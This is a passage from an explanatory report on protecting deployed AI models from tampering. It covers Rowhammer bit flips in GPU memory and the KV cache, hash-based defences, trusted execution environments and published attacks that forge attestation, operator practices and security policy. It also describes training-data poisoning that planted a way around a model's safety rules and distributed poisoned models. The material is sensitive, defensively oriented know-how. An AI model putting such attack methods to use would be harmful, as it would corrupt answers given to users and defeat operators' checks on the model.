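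Depending on its position, a flip changed between 20% and 92% of the replies that used the damaged block. It had no effect on requests that began with different text. An operator could therefore test the model with its own prompts and find no errors while one customer's chatbot gave altered answers.

The researchers also sent 100 further requests after each flip, and the share of altered replies stayed about the same. A frequently used block can remain in memory indefinitely because vLLM removes the least recently used blocks first.

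Their defence calculates a SHA-256 digest when vLLM finishes a block and checks it every time a new request reuses the block. If the digest doesn't match, vLLM discards the block and recalculates it from the weights. The defence caught all 120 flips in a test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips. A flip just after the check can still affect the current batch of requests, but the next check will find it.

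The researchers measured no loss of speed, but they served one request at a time on a machine whose main processor and GPU share memory. On a server with separate GPUs, their program would have to copy each block to host memory for hashing. A block from Qwen3-8B is about 2.25 MiB. If the shared instructions were 10,000 tokens long, the program would copy about 1.4 GiB for each request. The researchers suggest hashing on the GPU to shorten the time between checking a block and using it, which would also avoid the copying.

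Nobody has yet used Rowhammer to hit a chosen block of this kind in a real service. Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the problem to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026 and offered a patch, which the maintainers declined because they did not consider the threat plausible in current deployments. That is reasonable for deliberate attacks, which would require a shared GPU and precise control over the flip. But an accidental bit flip would have the same effect, and the check would catch it too.

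The defence covers only shared blocks that vLLM reuses. It doesn't check the weights, the rest of the KV cache, or the code that multiplies matrices, which GPUBreach altered to ruin a model's accuracy. To verify a running service, an operator would need a different check for each of these.

### When the machine running the check is compromised

An attacker who controls the host could replace the stored digest with one that matches the altered weights, or make the checking program report success without checking anything. A remote computer can request a new hash that includes a random number, so that the host can't reuse an old one. But the host could calculate the new hash from a clean copy of the weights on its drive while users still get answers from the altered copy in memory.

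Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine running Sentry is secure. The detection rates for *LM-Fix* and the KV-cache defence similarly depend on the checking program and its reference data being intact. This assumption is reasonable for cosmic rays, worn memory and an attacker who can flip only a few bits in someone else's data, but not for an attacker who controls the kernel. With attacks like GPUBreach, an attacker who controls only the GPU's memory may also be able to alter a checking program that runs on the GPU.

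One partial solution is for an operator to test the model from outside, by sending it questions with known answers from a separate computer through the same route as customers' requests. If the compromised host can't tell the tests from ordinary traffic, it can't answer correctly only when tested. However, the operator sees only the model's text, so small numerical changes may not show. A model altered to give bad advice on one subject would also pass unless a test question covered that subject.

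Spoczynski and Melara propose running the check inside hardware-protected areas that cover the main processor and the GPU. A signed hardware report would show that nobody has tampered with the checking program. When they published their design in October 2025, they could hash models on ordinary GPUs, but the protection against a compromised host depended on Intel hardware features that weren't yet available.

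## Encrypted memory and hardware attestation

Chip makers designed the trusted execution environment (TEE) to protect a program or a whole virtual machine from an intruder who controls the rest of the computer. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated Intel's and AMD's versions several times, once with $159 worth of parts.

### What a TEE promises

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, lists three properties of a trusted execution environment (TEE). The operating system's kernel cannot access the TEE's memory, nobody can use debugging tools to watch or alter the program inside it, and the hardware can attest to the software that the TEE started with.

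An AI service may involve three parties that don't fully trust one another: the company that owns the model, the user who sends it data, and the cloud provider that owns the machines. The model's owner wants to keep the weights from the provider, and the user may want to keep conversations from both companies. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models, so the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to be the only place where it does so.

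### Attestation step by step

Suppose a developer wants to run its model in another company's data centre. It stores the weights there in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the TEE gets the key, and the process works roughly as follows:

1. As the TEE starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it. Engineers call the resulting digest the measurement.
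2. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware puts the public key in a report with the measurement and signs the report with a secret key of its own. The chip's manufacturer vouches for that signing key.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one. It can also check whether the machine has the latest security updates, as Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains.
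4. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the TEE has the matching private key, so only the TEE can decrypt the weights.

A user's software can make the same checks before it sends a prompt. The checks are worthless if someone obtains the signing key, because that person can sign a report describing any software, including software that has never run.

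The measurement doesn't necessarily identify the model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program in the TEE is a general-purpose loader that can run many models, so the measurement is the same for all of them. A user who wants to know which weights are in use needs further evidence, such as the root hash that Modelwrap includes in the TEE's start-up settings.

### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

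A processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it when it returns. Encryption provides secrecy, because someone who reads the chips sees only scrambled bits. It doesn't provide integrity, which is the ability to detect that someone has changed the data, or freshness, which is the ability to detect that someone has put old data back.

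Intel's current server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which works on 16-byte blocks, each large enough to hold eight BF16 weights. If someone changes a single bit of an encrypted block of weights, decryption scrambles all eight. The processor can't detect the change, because every possible encrypted block decrypts to eight BF16 values.

The attacker can't choose the new weights, which are effectively random. In BF16, a random number has a 50% chance of having a magnitude of 2 or more, while trained weights are usually well below 1. At least one of the eight scrambled weights has a 98% chance of being larger than a billion in magnitude or not being a valid finite number. A model with such a weight will probably produce nonsense or crash. Tampering with INT8 weights would scramble 16 of them at once, but each would stay within its normal range, so the damage might be less obvious.

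Encryption therefore makes it very hard to plant a particular falsehood in a model by changing its encrypted weights, but an attacker can still easily wreck the model. Encryption also makes accidental errors worse. If a bit flips in encrypted memory and ECC doesn't correct it, the error corrupts eight weights instead of one.

To detect changes, the processor can calculate a short authentication code from each block's data and a secret key, and store the code with the block. An attacker without the key can't calculate the correct code for an altered block. ECC check bits follow a public formula, so they offer no protection against someone who can rewrite both the data and the check bits.

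An authentication code doesn't stop an attacker from restoring an old block together with its old code. Suppose a virtual machine holds version 1 of a model on Monday and loads version 2 into the same memory on Tuesday. If the encryption key hasn't changed, someone who copied Monday's blocks and codes can put them back, and every check will pass. The model would then run partly on old weights.

To prevent replay, the processor has to store a value that the attacker can't roll back, such as the root of a hash tree kept on the chip. Intel's first TEE, SGX, protected memory against replay on PCs but covered no more than 512 MB, enough for about 270 million 16-bit weights. The server version can cover 1 TB. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up the stronger guarantees to reach that size.

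Replay threatens weights less than most other data, because weights normally stay the same while a model is running, so an old copy of a block is usually identical to the current one. The risk is greater while a server is loading a model, and for data that change often, such as page tables and the KV cache.

### AMD, Intel and NVIDIA

AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts the memory of each protected virtual machine and keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory. According to *Mior* (2026), encryption keeps the memory secret, while the table protects its integrity. The table stops the hypervisor from writing to a customer's pages, but it can't stop someone from changing the memory chips' contents directly, because those changes bypass the processor.

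Intel's equivalent, TDX, gives control of each virtual machine's page tables to trusted firmware. TDX's default integrity mode, logical integrity, is meant to stop the host's software from tampering with protected memory. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds authentication codes, and Intel (2025) says its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors support it. Neither mode provides freshness. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel intends to drop SGX in favour of TDX.

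NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for its GPUs with the H100. The card blocks the host from reading its memory, turns off debugging features and produces its own attestation. Prompts and weights travel encrypted between the CPU's TEE and the card. The card then decrypts them and keeps them unencrypted in its memory while the model runs.

The H100 does not encrypt its HBM or protect it with authentication codes. NVIDIA relies instead on access controls and on the HBM being hard to reach physically. ECC is the only check on the stored bits. If a faulty cell or a Rowhammer attack changed a weight in a way that ECC missed, confidential computing would not detect it.

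| System | Secrecy | Detects or blocks changes | Detects old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Encrypted host memory | Changes by host software only | No |
| Intel TDX, default mode | Encrypted host memory | Changes by host software only | No |
| Intel TDX, cryptographic integrity | Encrypted host memory | Yes, using authentication codes | No |
| NVIDIA H100 | Access controls, with unencrypted HBM | Access controls and ECC | No |

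Newer hardware improves the connection between the CPU and GPU. According to SecurityWeek, Intel's TDX Connect gives the GPU's TEE an encrypted link and direct access to the protected virtual machine's memory. In December 2025, Intel (2025) disclosed flaws affecting TDX Connect, which it rated low in severity, that could leak information or give an attacker extra privileges. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt the links between cards.

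### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows a GPU down mainly when data enter or leave it. In 2024, Phala Network, which sells confidential computing services, tested language models on H100s and found that the protected mode slowed typical requests by less than 7%. The slowdown almost disappeared with larger models and longer texts. Phala had an interest in a low figure, but a low figure makes technical sense because running a language model moves little data into or out of the GPU. A 10,000-token prompt takes up only about 40 kilobytes, while a GPU running a 70 GB model may read all 70 GB from its own unencrypted memory to produce a single token.

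Loading the model is slower because all the weights have to cross the encrypted connection. In NVIDIA's early measurements, encrypted transfers to the H100 ran at about 4 GB per second. At that speed, a 70 GB model takes about 18 seconds to load, compared with one or two seconds over an unencrypted connection at full speed. The delay would hardly matter for a service that runs for weeks, but it might for one that often starts new copies.

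### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

In each attack below, the researchers inserted a small circuit board called an interposer between the processor and a memory module. They also controlled the machine's operating system, as a dishonest cloud provider would.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Guarantee that failed | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Integrity and freshness | False SEV-SNP reports |
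| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Secrecy | Stolen SGX signing key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy | Valid reports for any machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Freshness | False TDX measurement |

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed **Battering RAM**. Its interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, which allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory", as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). The team could read and write SGX memory at will and falsify SEV-SNP's attestation, according to the test equipment maker Keysight (2025). Intel and AMD had issued software fixes after BadRAM, an earlier attack by the Leuven group, but these didn't stop Battering RAM.

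WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed the traffic between the processor and memory. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. This was enough to recover the key that SGX uses to sign attestations.

TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5 memory, and so to TDX and the newest version of SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine with the highest trust rating. With that key, they could sign attestation reports for any computer, even one without a TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says the researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. It gives the attack time as about 15 minutes, while Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks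 Against Secure Enclaves*, gives it as three minutes.

TEE.fail has the most direct consequences for AI services. Chuang and colleagues ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection. Both still passed attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing because the researchers presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, without having to break the GPU. The software was supposed to confirm that the processor and the GPU belonged together, but it relied on Intel's attestation, which the attack let them forge.

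A user of such a service could make every recommended check and still send private conversations to an unprotected machine. The operator could also answer with a different model or altered weights. If a developer's key server accepted a forged report, it would release the key to the weights.

### DDRop

In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack that makes a server's memory silently discard new data, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The earlier TEE.fail attack could only observe memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active attack of this kind to work on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

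In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used old data to corrupt the page tables that Intel's trusted firmware creates. They then started their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with a legitimate machine's. Intel's hardware signed the false measurement, so the machine passed attestation. TDX's cryptographic integrity mode did not prevent this, because the data they changed was encrypted with their own virtual machine's key.

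In the default mode, the researchers could also attack someone else's virtual machine. They overwrote its settings without knowing the encryption key, so the new settings decrypted to random data. Each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on debug mode, which TDX normally blocks on such machines. After copying the victim's memory, they restored the original settings. The victim kept running, and its attestation did not change.

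These attacks targeted host memory. Nobody has published a similar attack on the HBM of a data-centre GPU, which has no socket for an interposer. But the processor's TEE holds the keys for its encrypted connection to the GPU and determines what the GPU loads. An attacker who controls that TEE could probably send the GPU altered weights without touching the GPU's memory chips.

### Attacks that need no physical access

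A TEE is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls the host's software, but several recent attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP require only that control. *Mior* (September 2026) tampers with the connections inside the processor before SEV-SNP has finished setting up its protections, which lets a malicious hypervisor read and modify a protected virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. *Fabricked*, from earlier in 2026, broke SEV-SNP through the same connections. *CacheWarp* (2024) had already shown that software alone could make SEV-SNP lose new data, an effect that DDRop later achieved with an interposer.

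Other attacks leak data without changing it. *SKYFALL*, due to appear at a conference in 2027, extracts data from SEV-SNP virtual machines. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) is a response to a paper in which a malicious host infers secrets from how a TDX virtual machine uses memory. Intel says software inside the TEE can prevent this by following Intel's security guidelines.

Software attacks are easier to carry out at scale than physical ones, because an intruder can repeat them on every vulnerable server without entering the building. The flaws they exploit are also often easier to fix. Once the manufacturer releases an update, a key server can withhold keys from machines that haven't installed it.

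The way users connect to a TEE may also have a weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a user's software can verify a legitimate server and then send its encrypted data to a malicious one without detecting the switch. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp.

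### Is physical access a fair exception?

Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks like these. Intel said its memory encryption offers limited secrecy against someone with physical access, and no protection against changes or replay. It did not plan to register Battering RAM or WireTap as vulnerabilities, and in *TEE.fail* (2025) it took the same position on the later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

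Intel had already published the same limits for SGX in 2021. The position is reasonable if a cloud customer is worried about other customers or hackers on the internet, because those attackers can't open a server to install an interposer.

The reply is much less convincing if the customer wants protection from the provider, which controls physical access to the servers. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers consider dishonest cloud employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement realistic attackers. DDRop's interposer takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

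A large provider probably has good locks, cameras and staff checks, and would lose a lot of business if customers discovered it was spying on them. These are reasons to trust the provider, but a customer can't confirm them from an ordinary attestation report.

The TEE.fail attack doesn't require access to the customer's server. An attacker can steal a key from a machine they control and use it to sign reports that appear to come from a sound TEE. If they also diverted the customer's connection, they could impersonate the service even if the real provider's data centre was secure.

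The customer can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from particular machines. Intel says that the owners of a platform can identify which certificates belong to machines they control. Chuang and colleagues recommend verifying a machine's location or keeping a list of processors known to be in secure buildings, and say that several services have started to do so. An attacker would then have to reach one of the listed machines. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so stronger encryption will require new ones.

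### A report about the past

A newly signed attestation report contains the launch measurement taken when the TEE started. If a TEE starts on Monday and an intruder exploits a bug in its program on Wednesday, a report requested on Friday still gives Monday's measurement.

Requesting new reports can still reveal that someone has restarted the TEE with different software, or that the machine lacks a recent security update. TDX also lets software add measurements after the TEE starts, so a program inside it could regularly report a new hash of the weights, but users would have to trust that the program was still working correctly.

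### Anthropic's confidential inference design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls every machine and network around the TEE. The TEE can communicate with the outside only through one tunnel to the host, and everything secret that passes through it should be encrypted.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include a GPU. A card with its own trusted execution environment (TEE), such as the H100, can receive encrypted data directly. If the card lacks a TEE, the operator can reserve it for the processor's TEE, but the data then travel to the card unencrypted. They call this second approach "not airtight".

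Much of the paper concerns where to run the key server, because anyone who controls it can obtain the weights without attacking the TEE:

| Location of the key server | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Convenient, and may already support attestation | A stolen administrator account could change the rules and release the key |
| A machine belonging to the model's owner | The cloud provider doesn't control it | The owner has to build it securely and check attestations correctly |
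| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Harder to build, especially without permanent storage |

For very sensitive models, the paper suggests keeping the key server offline except when a TEE needs to load the weights. Operators should also withdraw access from old versions of the TEE's software. Otherwise an attacker could start an outdated version with a known flaw, pass attestation and use the flaw to take the weights.

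Attestation confirms that the expected program started, but not that the program is safe. The paper therefore recommends letting everyone involved inspect the source code. It also recommends reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. A user can then compile the code and check that the program's measurement matches the one in the attestation report.

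The design would block many attacks that start from a compromised kernel or management controller, as long as the TEE itself isn't compromised. But its stated goals are code integrity and data confidentiality, and it doesn't check the weights after loading. It also doesn't cover the security of connections between accelerators, which matters for any model too large for a single GPU.

RAND's security framework recommends confidential computing for models whose theft would be especially dangerous, and requires the trusted execution environment (TEE) to include protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their server processors don't provide this protection. To meet RAND's requirement with today's hardware, operators have to add it separately.

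## How AI operators protect model integrity in practice

Small operators are more exposed to the published attacks than the companies behind the best-known chatbots. Researchers have flipped bits in workstation graphics cards, which small clouds and universities often share among users, while the largest models run on data-centre accelerators. But much of the published security policy for AI aims to prevent the theft of a large company's secret weights. A firm that runs a freely available model doesn't need to keep the weights secret, but it still needs to protect its copy from corruption.

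### Who is most exposed

All the confirmed bit flips are in NVIDIA cards with GDDR6 memory. In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues tested only NVIDIA cards, which they say make up almost 90% of the cloud GPU market. Their results provide little evidence about Google's TPUs or AMD's accelerators.

Model size also matters, because a large language model leaves little room on its accelerators for another customer's data. A popular service runs many copies of its model. If someone altered one of 50 copies, about 2% of requests would go to it, whereas a small firm with a single copy would give altered answers to everyone.

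The Next Web points out that even a card used by only one customer is exposed if it runs untrusted code, such as a downloaded model, a package that a training program installs, or an AI agent. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* describes the attack as more relevant to cloud gaming servers, AI training clusters and other shared machines than to ordinary home users.

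The published attacks suggest this rough ranking:

| Deployment | Typical memory | Exposure to Rowhammer | Other ways to reach the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cloud that shares workstation cards | GDDR6, sometimes with ECC off | High | Container flaws, weak host settings |
| University or office workstation with several users | GDDR6 | High | Stolen passwords, shared folders |
| Firm running an open model on its own card | GDDR6 or GDDR7 | Moderate, because malicious software must first get onto the machine | Write access to stored files |
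| Customer renting whole accelerators from a major cloud | HBM with ECC | Low | The provider's staff, firmware and host software |
| Leading developer serving its own model | HBM with ECC | Low | Insiders, firmware, stolen credentials |
| Home PC | GDDR6 or GDDR7 | Low | Malicious downloads |

Small firms often choose open models such as Qwen or Llama because they are free and fit on cheaper GPUs. A model with 14 billion 16-bit weights takes up 28 GB, which leaves 20 GB free on an A6000. A firm of ten people may have nobody whose job includes reading NVIDIA's security notices.

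At a university, many students and researchers may have ordinary accounts on one workstation and use the same GPU for weeks, which gives an attacker time to prepare. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues needed about four days to find usable errors on an A6000 with ECC on, and then less than two minutes to gain control of the card's memory.

### How clouds share graphics cards

Cloud providers can share a GPU among customers by letting their programs take turns on the processor, a method called time-slicing. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues describe it as a standard feature of today's GPUs. Their attack uses timing differences to spy on another program. Time-slicing also matters for integrity, because a program's data can stay in the GPU's memory while the program waits its turn. Lin and colleagues name Google's Kubernetes Engine as one service that supports time-slicing.

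A provider can instead divide a card in hardware. GPUBreach says providers mainly do this on server accelerators with HBM, so the cards with stronger separation tend to be the ones that have so far resisted Rowhammer. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 server card, which has GDDR7 and can be divided into four parts, is an exception.

Whether customers can control ECC depends on the cloud provider. Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that Amazon and Google let customers turn it off on the GPUs they rent. A customer who does this on a whole rented card mainly puts their own work at risk. Besides the two providers that leave ECC off by default, the GPUThor researchers found one that gave them no option to turn it on for the A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards they rented. Customers renting those cards therefore couldn't follow NVIDIA's main advice on Rowhammer.

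An attacker can still cause crashes when ECC is on. The conference version of *GPUThor* reports about one crash per hour on an A6000, while earlier news reports said one every two hours. Lin and colleagues estimate one every 20 minutes on an A5000. A cloud system can take up to 20 minutes to recover, so an attacker who resumed immediately after each recovery could keep an A5000 out of service about half the time.

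Providers can watch for such attacks, but the card's own counters have limits. The count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising. A provider that reads the counter every few minutes would probably see the sudden increase, but one that reads it monthly might see only a total that had stopped growing weeks earlier. Row replacements can also miss an attack, because silent errors don't trigger them.

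The researchers also advise providers not to share a card among customers who don't trust one another. This is expensive for the small cloud providers that most need to do it. The Next Web says they sell shared GPU time by the hour, and that giving each customer a separate card would raise prices. ECC also costs money. If it slowed every card by the full 10% that researchers have measured, a provider would need about 111 cards to do the work of 100.

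### Whether operators verify the weights

Some publishers now sign their models, but they usually leave customers to check the signatures. NVIDIA tells users of its model catalogue to install a separate tool, download the model and its signature, and fetch a certificate before running the check. Customers can automate these steps, but they can also run the model without them.

By default, the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang don't require a signature before they load a model. Ollama, another popular serving program, compares each file it downloads with a SHA-256 digest, which catches a damaged download but not later changes to the file.

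Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) write that developers rarely use cryptography to tie their claims about a model's training data, code and security scans to the model's files, so teams enforce their rules inconsistently. They propose a gate that would check the evidence for these claims before admitting a model to a trusted system. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* would have the platforms that distribute models enforce signing.

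The stored file of model weights is often easy to change. According to tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026), a post on a personal blog, most companies keep their customised models in online storage. Every data scientist, several automated accounts and a training job with administrator rights can typically write to it. Anyone who stole credentials from one of them could replace the weights without attacking memory.

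Operators need to protect a model's templates and settings as well as its weights. After researchers poisoned a model through NVIDIA's NemoClaw software, eSecurity Planet advised companies to keep known-good copies of the templates and settings, watch them for changes, and rehearse their response to a poisoned model.

### What security commitments cover

The best-known framework for protecting weights, which RAND published in 2024, defines five levels of security. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies. RAND deliberately limited the framework to theft but acknowledged that integrity also matters.

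Many measures against theft, such as limiting who can access the weights, also make tampering harder, but some don't. RAND expects the size of the largest models to make theft easier to detect or prevent, because a thief has to copy terabytes of data. But someone who tampers with a model may change only a few bytes and doesn't need to copy any data out.

RAND also says that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has made it public. That is true for keeping the weights secret, but a hospital that uses a public model still needs its own copy to be correct.

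More recent proposals go further. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built centres to protect models against the most capable states. The design would divide the system into strictly separated parts and use one-way data links. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the 2024 framework's highest security level. Both cover tampering as well as theft. By contrast, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which adapts the original framework to technical know-how, again concentrates on disclosure.

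Leading AI companies have published policies that require stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic said the stricter security standard it introduced in May 2025 was meant to make model weights harder to steal. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework bases its security levels on the harm that stolen weights could do. The companies may do more than these policies describe, since RAND notes that they can't responsibly publish every detail of their security.

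Two voluntary government guidance documents address tampering. Guidelines from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the US cybersecurity agency and their partners (2023) recommend that developers hash or sign model files as soon as training ends. Guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners (2024) advises operators to make weights harder to copy and to verify files with signatures and checksums.

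The EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist outsiders who try to change the systems' behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. This wording seems broad enough to cover altered weights. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't specify which threats this covers.

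The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025 to help AI developers comply with the AI Act, describes security threats mainly as leaks and theft. It exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. A thief would gain little by stealing the exempt model, but altering it could still harm its users.

| Text | Theft or tampering | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
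| RAND on model weights, 2024 | Theft | "theft, copying, or mimicry" |
| RAND on inference data centres, 2026 | Both | "confidentiality and integrity of model weights" |
| RAND on algorithmic insights, 2026 | Theft | "unauthorized disclosure" |
| Nevo's proposal | Both | "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage" |
| Anthropic's security standard, 2025 | Theft | "harder to steal model weights" |
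| UK-led guidelines, 2023 | Both | "cryptographic hashes and/or signatures" |
| US-led deployment advice, 2024 | Both | "origin and integrity" |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Both | "alter their use, outputs or performance" |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Not specified | "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Mainly theft | "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" |

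### Why the gap persists

Hardware researchers, corporate security teams and policy analysts have mostly worked on different problems. According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* (2025), research on Rowhammer defences focused for years on ordinary processors, while GPUs seemed less of a threat. Osborne says companies' AI security teams focused on the application layer, the software that users interact with. Policy analysts, following RAND, focused on theft.

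Testing graphics memory is also expensive. In SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against Nvidia GPU*, the GPUHammer team explains that researchers can easily swap an ordinary computer's memory modules, but graphics memory is soldered to the card. Testing another set of chips means buying or renting another card, which can cost thousands of dollars. Data-centre accelerators, which run the largest models, cost far more, so researchers without a large budget are least able to test them.

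Chip makers' secrecy about their defences has also misled researchers. GPUThor found that earlier studies had misjudged how often the built-in defence acts on these cards, which made the cards look safer than they were.

Embargoes give manufacturers time to respond but also delay warnings to operators. At NVIDIA's request, the GPUThor researchers waited almost four months to publish. For most of that time, the latest public advice was still the 2025 notice that relied on ECC. Existing cards can't be fully fixed without new hardware, but The Next Web reported that the researchers planned to release their attack code on 15 November.

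Companies also have weaker commercial reasons to protect integrity than availability. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that an outage directly reduces revenue and annoys customers. A slightly wrong answer may cost the company nothing until someone notices it. ECC, by contrast, immediately slows cards and reduces their usable memory.

Responsibility is divided too, because different companies control what determines the risk. One manufacturer makes the memory, NVIDIA designs the card, and a cloud provider chooses the settings. The developer of an open model may not know that a cloud customer is using it.

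Geller expects leading AI developers to provide safeguards and the businesses that use their models to oversee them. This division of responsibility doesn't cover what a cloud provider owes a customer who can't turn on ECC. The maintainers of serving software can also reasonably see memory errors as somebody else's responsibility, as vLLM's maintainers did when they declined the patch for its KV cache.

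### Known attacks on AI systems

No one is publicly known to have used Rowhammer or firmware tampering to alter a deployed AI model. The published cases are all demonstrations by researchers. Kaspersky describes a hypothetical scenario in which an attacker rents a graphics chip and uses it to compromise the provider's whole infrastructure.

Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories. The text became part of DeepSeek R1's training data and gave users a way around the finished model's safety rules. An intern at ByteDance also sabotaged models before release. According to tianpan.co, attackers have distributed poisoned models through hijacked accounts and under names that resemble those of real organisations.

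No hardware attacks on deployed models are known, but some may have gone undetected. Few operators compare the weights in memory with a trusted copy, and restarting the service would remove altered weights along with the evidence. Frequent Rowhammer attacks on cards with ECC would probably have been noticed, because they cause crashes and trigger reports that the card is defective. A careful intruder who used the kernel to change a few weights would leave fewer signs.

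### How much priority hardware attacks deserve

One argument against a large effort to stop hardware attacks is that much easier attacks exist. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported in *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* that a single visit to a malicious website could give an attacker full control of the model server on a developer's computer. GPUThor, by contrast, needed days of preparation on a particular kind of card when ECC was on. Someone with a stolen storage password could replace the whole model with one trained to misbehave, which gives far more control than flipping a few bits.

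Banerjee and Aarne think that integrity receives "insufficient attention", but they too give direct changes to the weights a lower priority than poisoned training data, which they consider the main threat. They think crude changes to the weights are easy to detect, because deleting weights leaves zeros and adding random noise makes the model's measured error jump. They also doubt that many criminals would bother. Their main concern about the weights is that someone could swap in a separately trained model, and they recommend signatures and checksums to prevent this.

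Their argument about detection is strongest during training, when developers save checkpoints and regularly measure the model's error. An operator serving a finished model may do neither. The argument is also weaker for changes designed to affect only a few answers, such as the false facts that Guo and colleagues planted in *TFL*.

People who want to give hardware a higher priority argue that a silent change can undermine every test made before release. This is the concern behind Eclypsium's "integrity gap". The company's chief executive, Yuriy Bulygin, says nobody can trust a model without trusting the infrastructure that runs it.

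The possible harm also grows as more people rely on AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used it daily or several times a week. They consider states the most likely attackers, and states have the resources to carry out difficult attacks.

The critics are probably right that operators should start with basic protections, since a small firm will gain more from restricting write access to its weights, turning on ECC and updating its software than from worrying about an undiscovered attack on HBM. Checks on the running model are still worthwhile even though Rowhammer is unlikely, because they also catch accidental errors and changes made through ordinary software, and some take up very little of the card's time.
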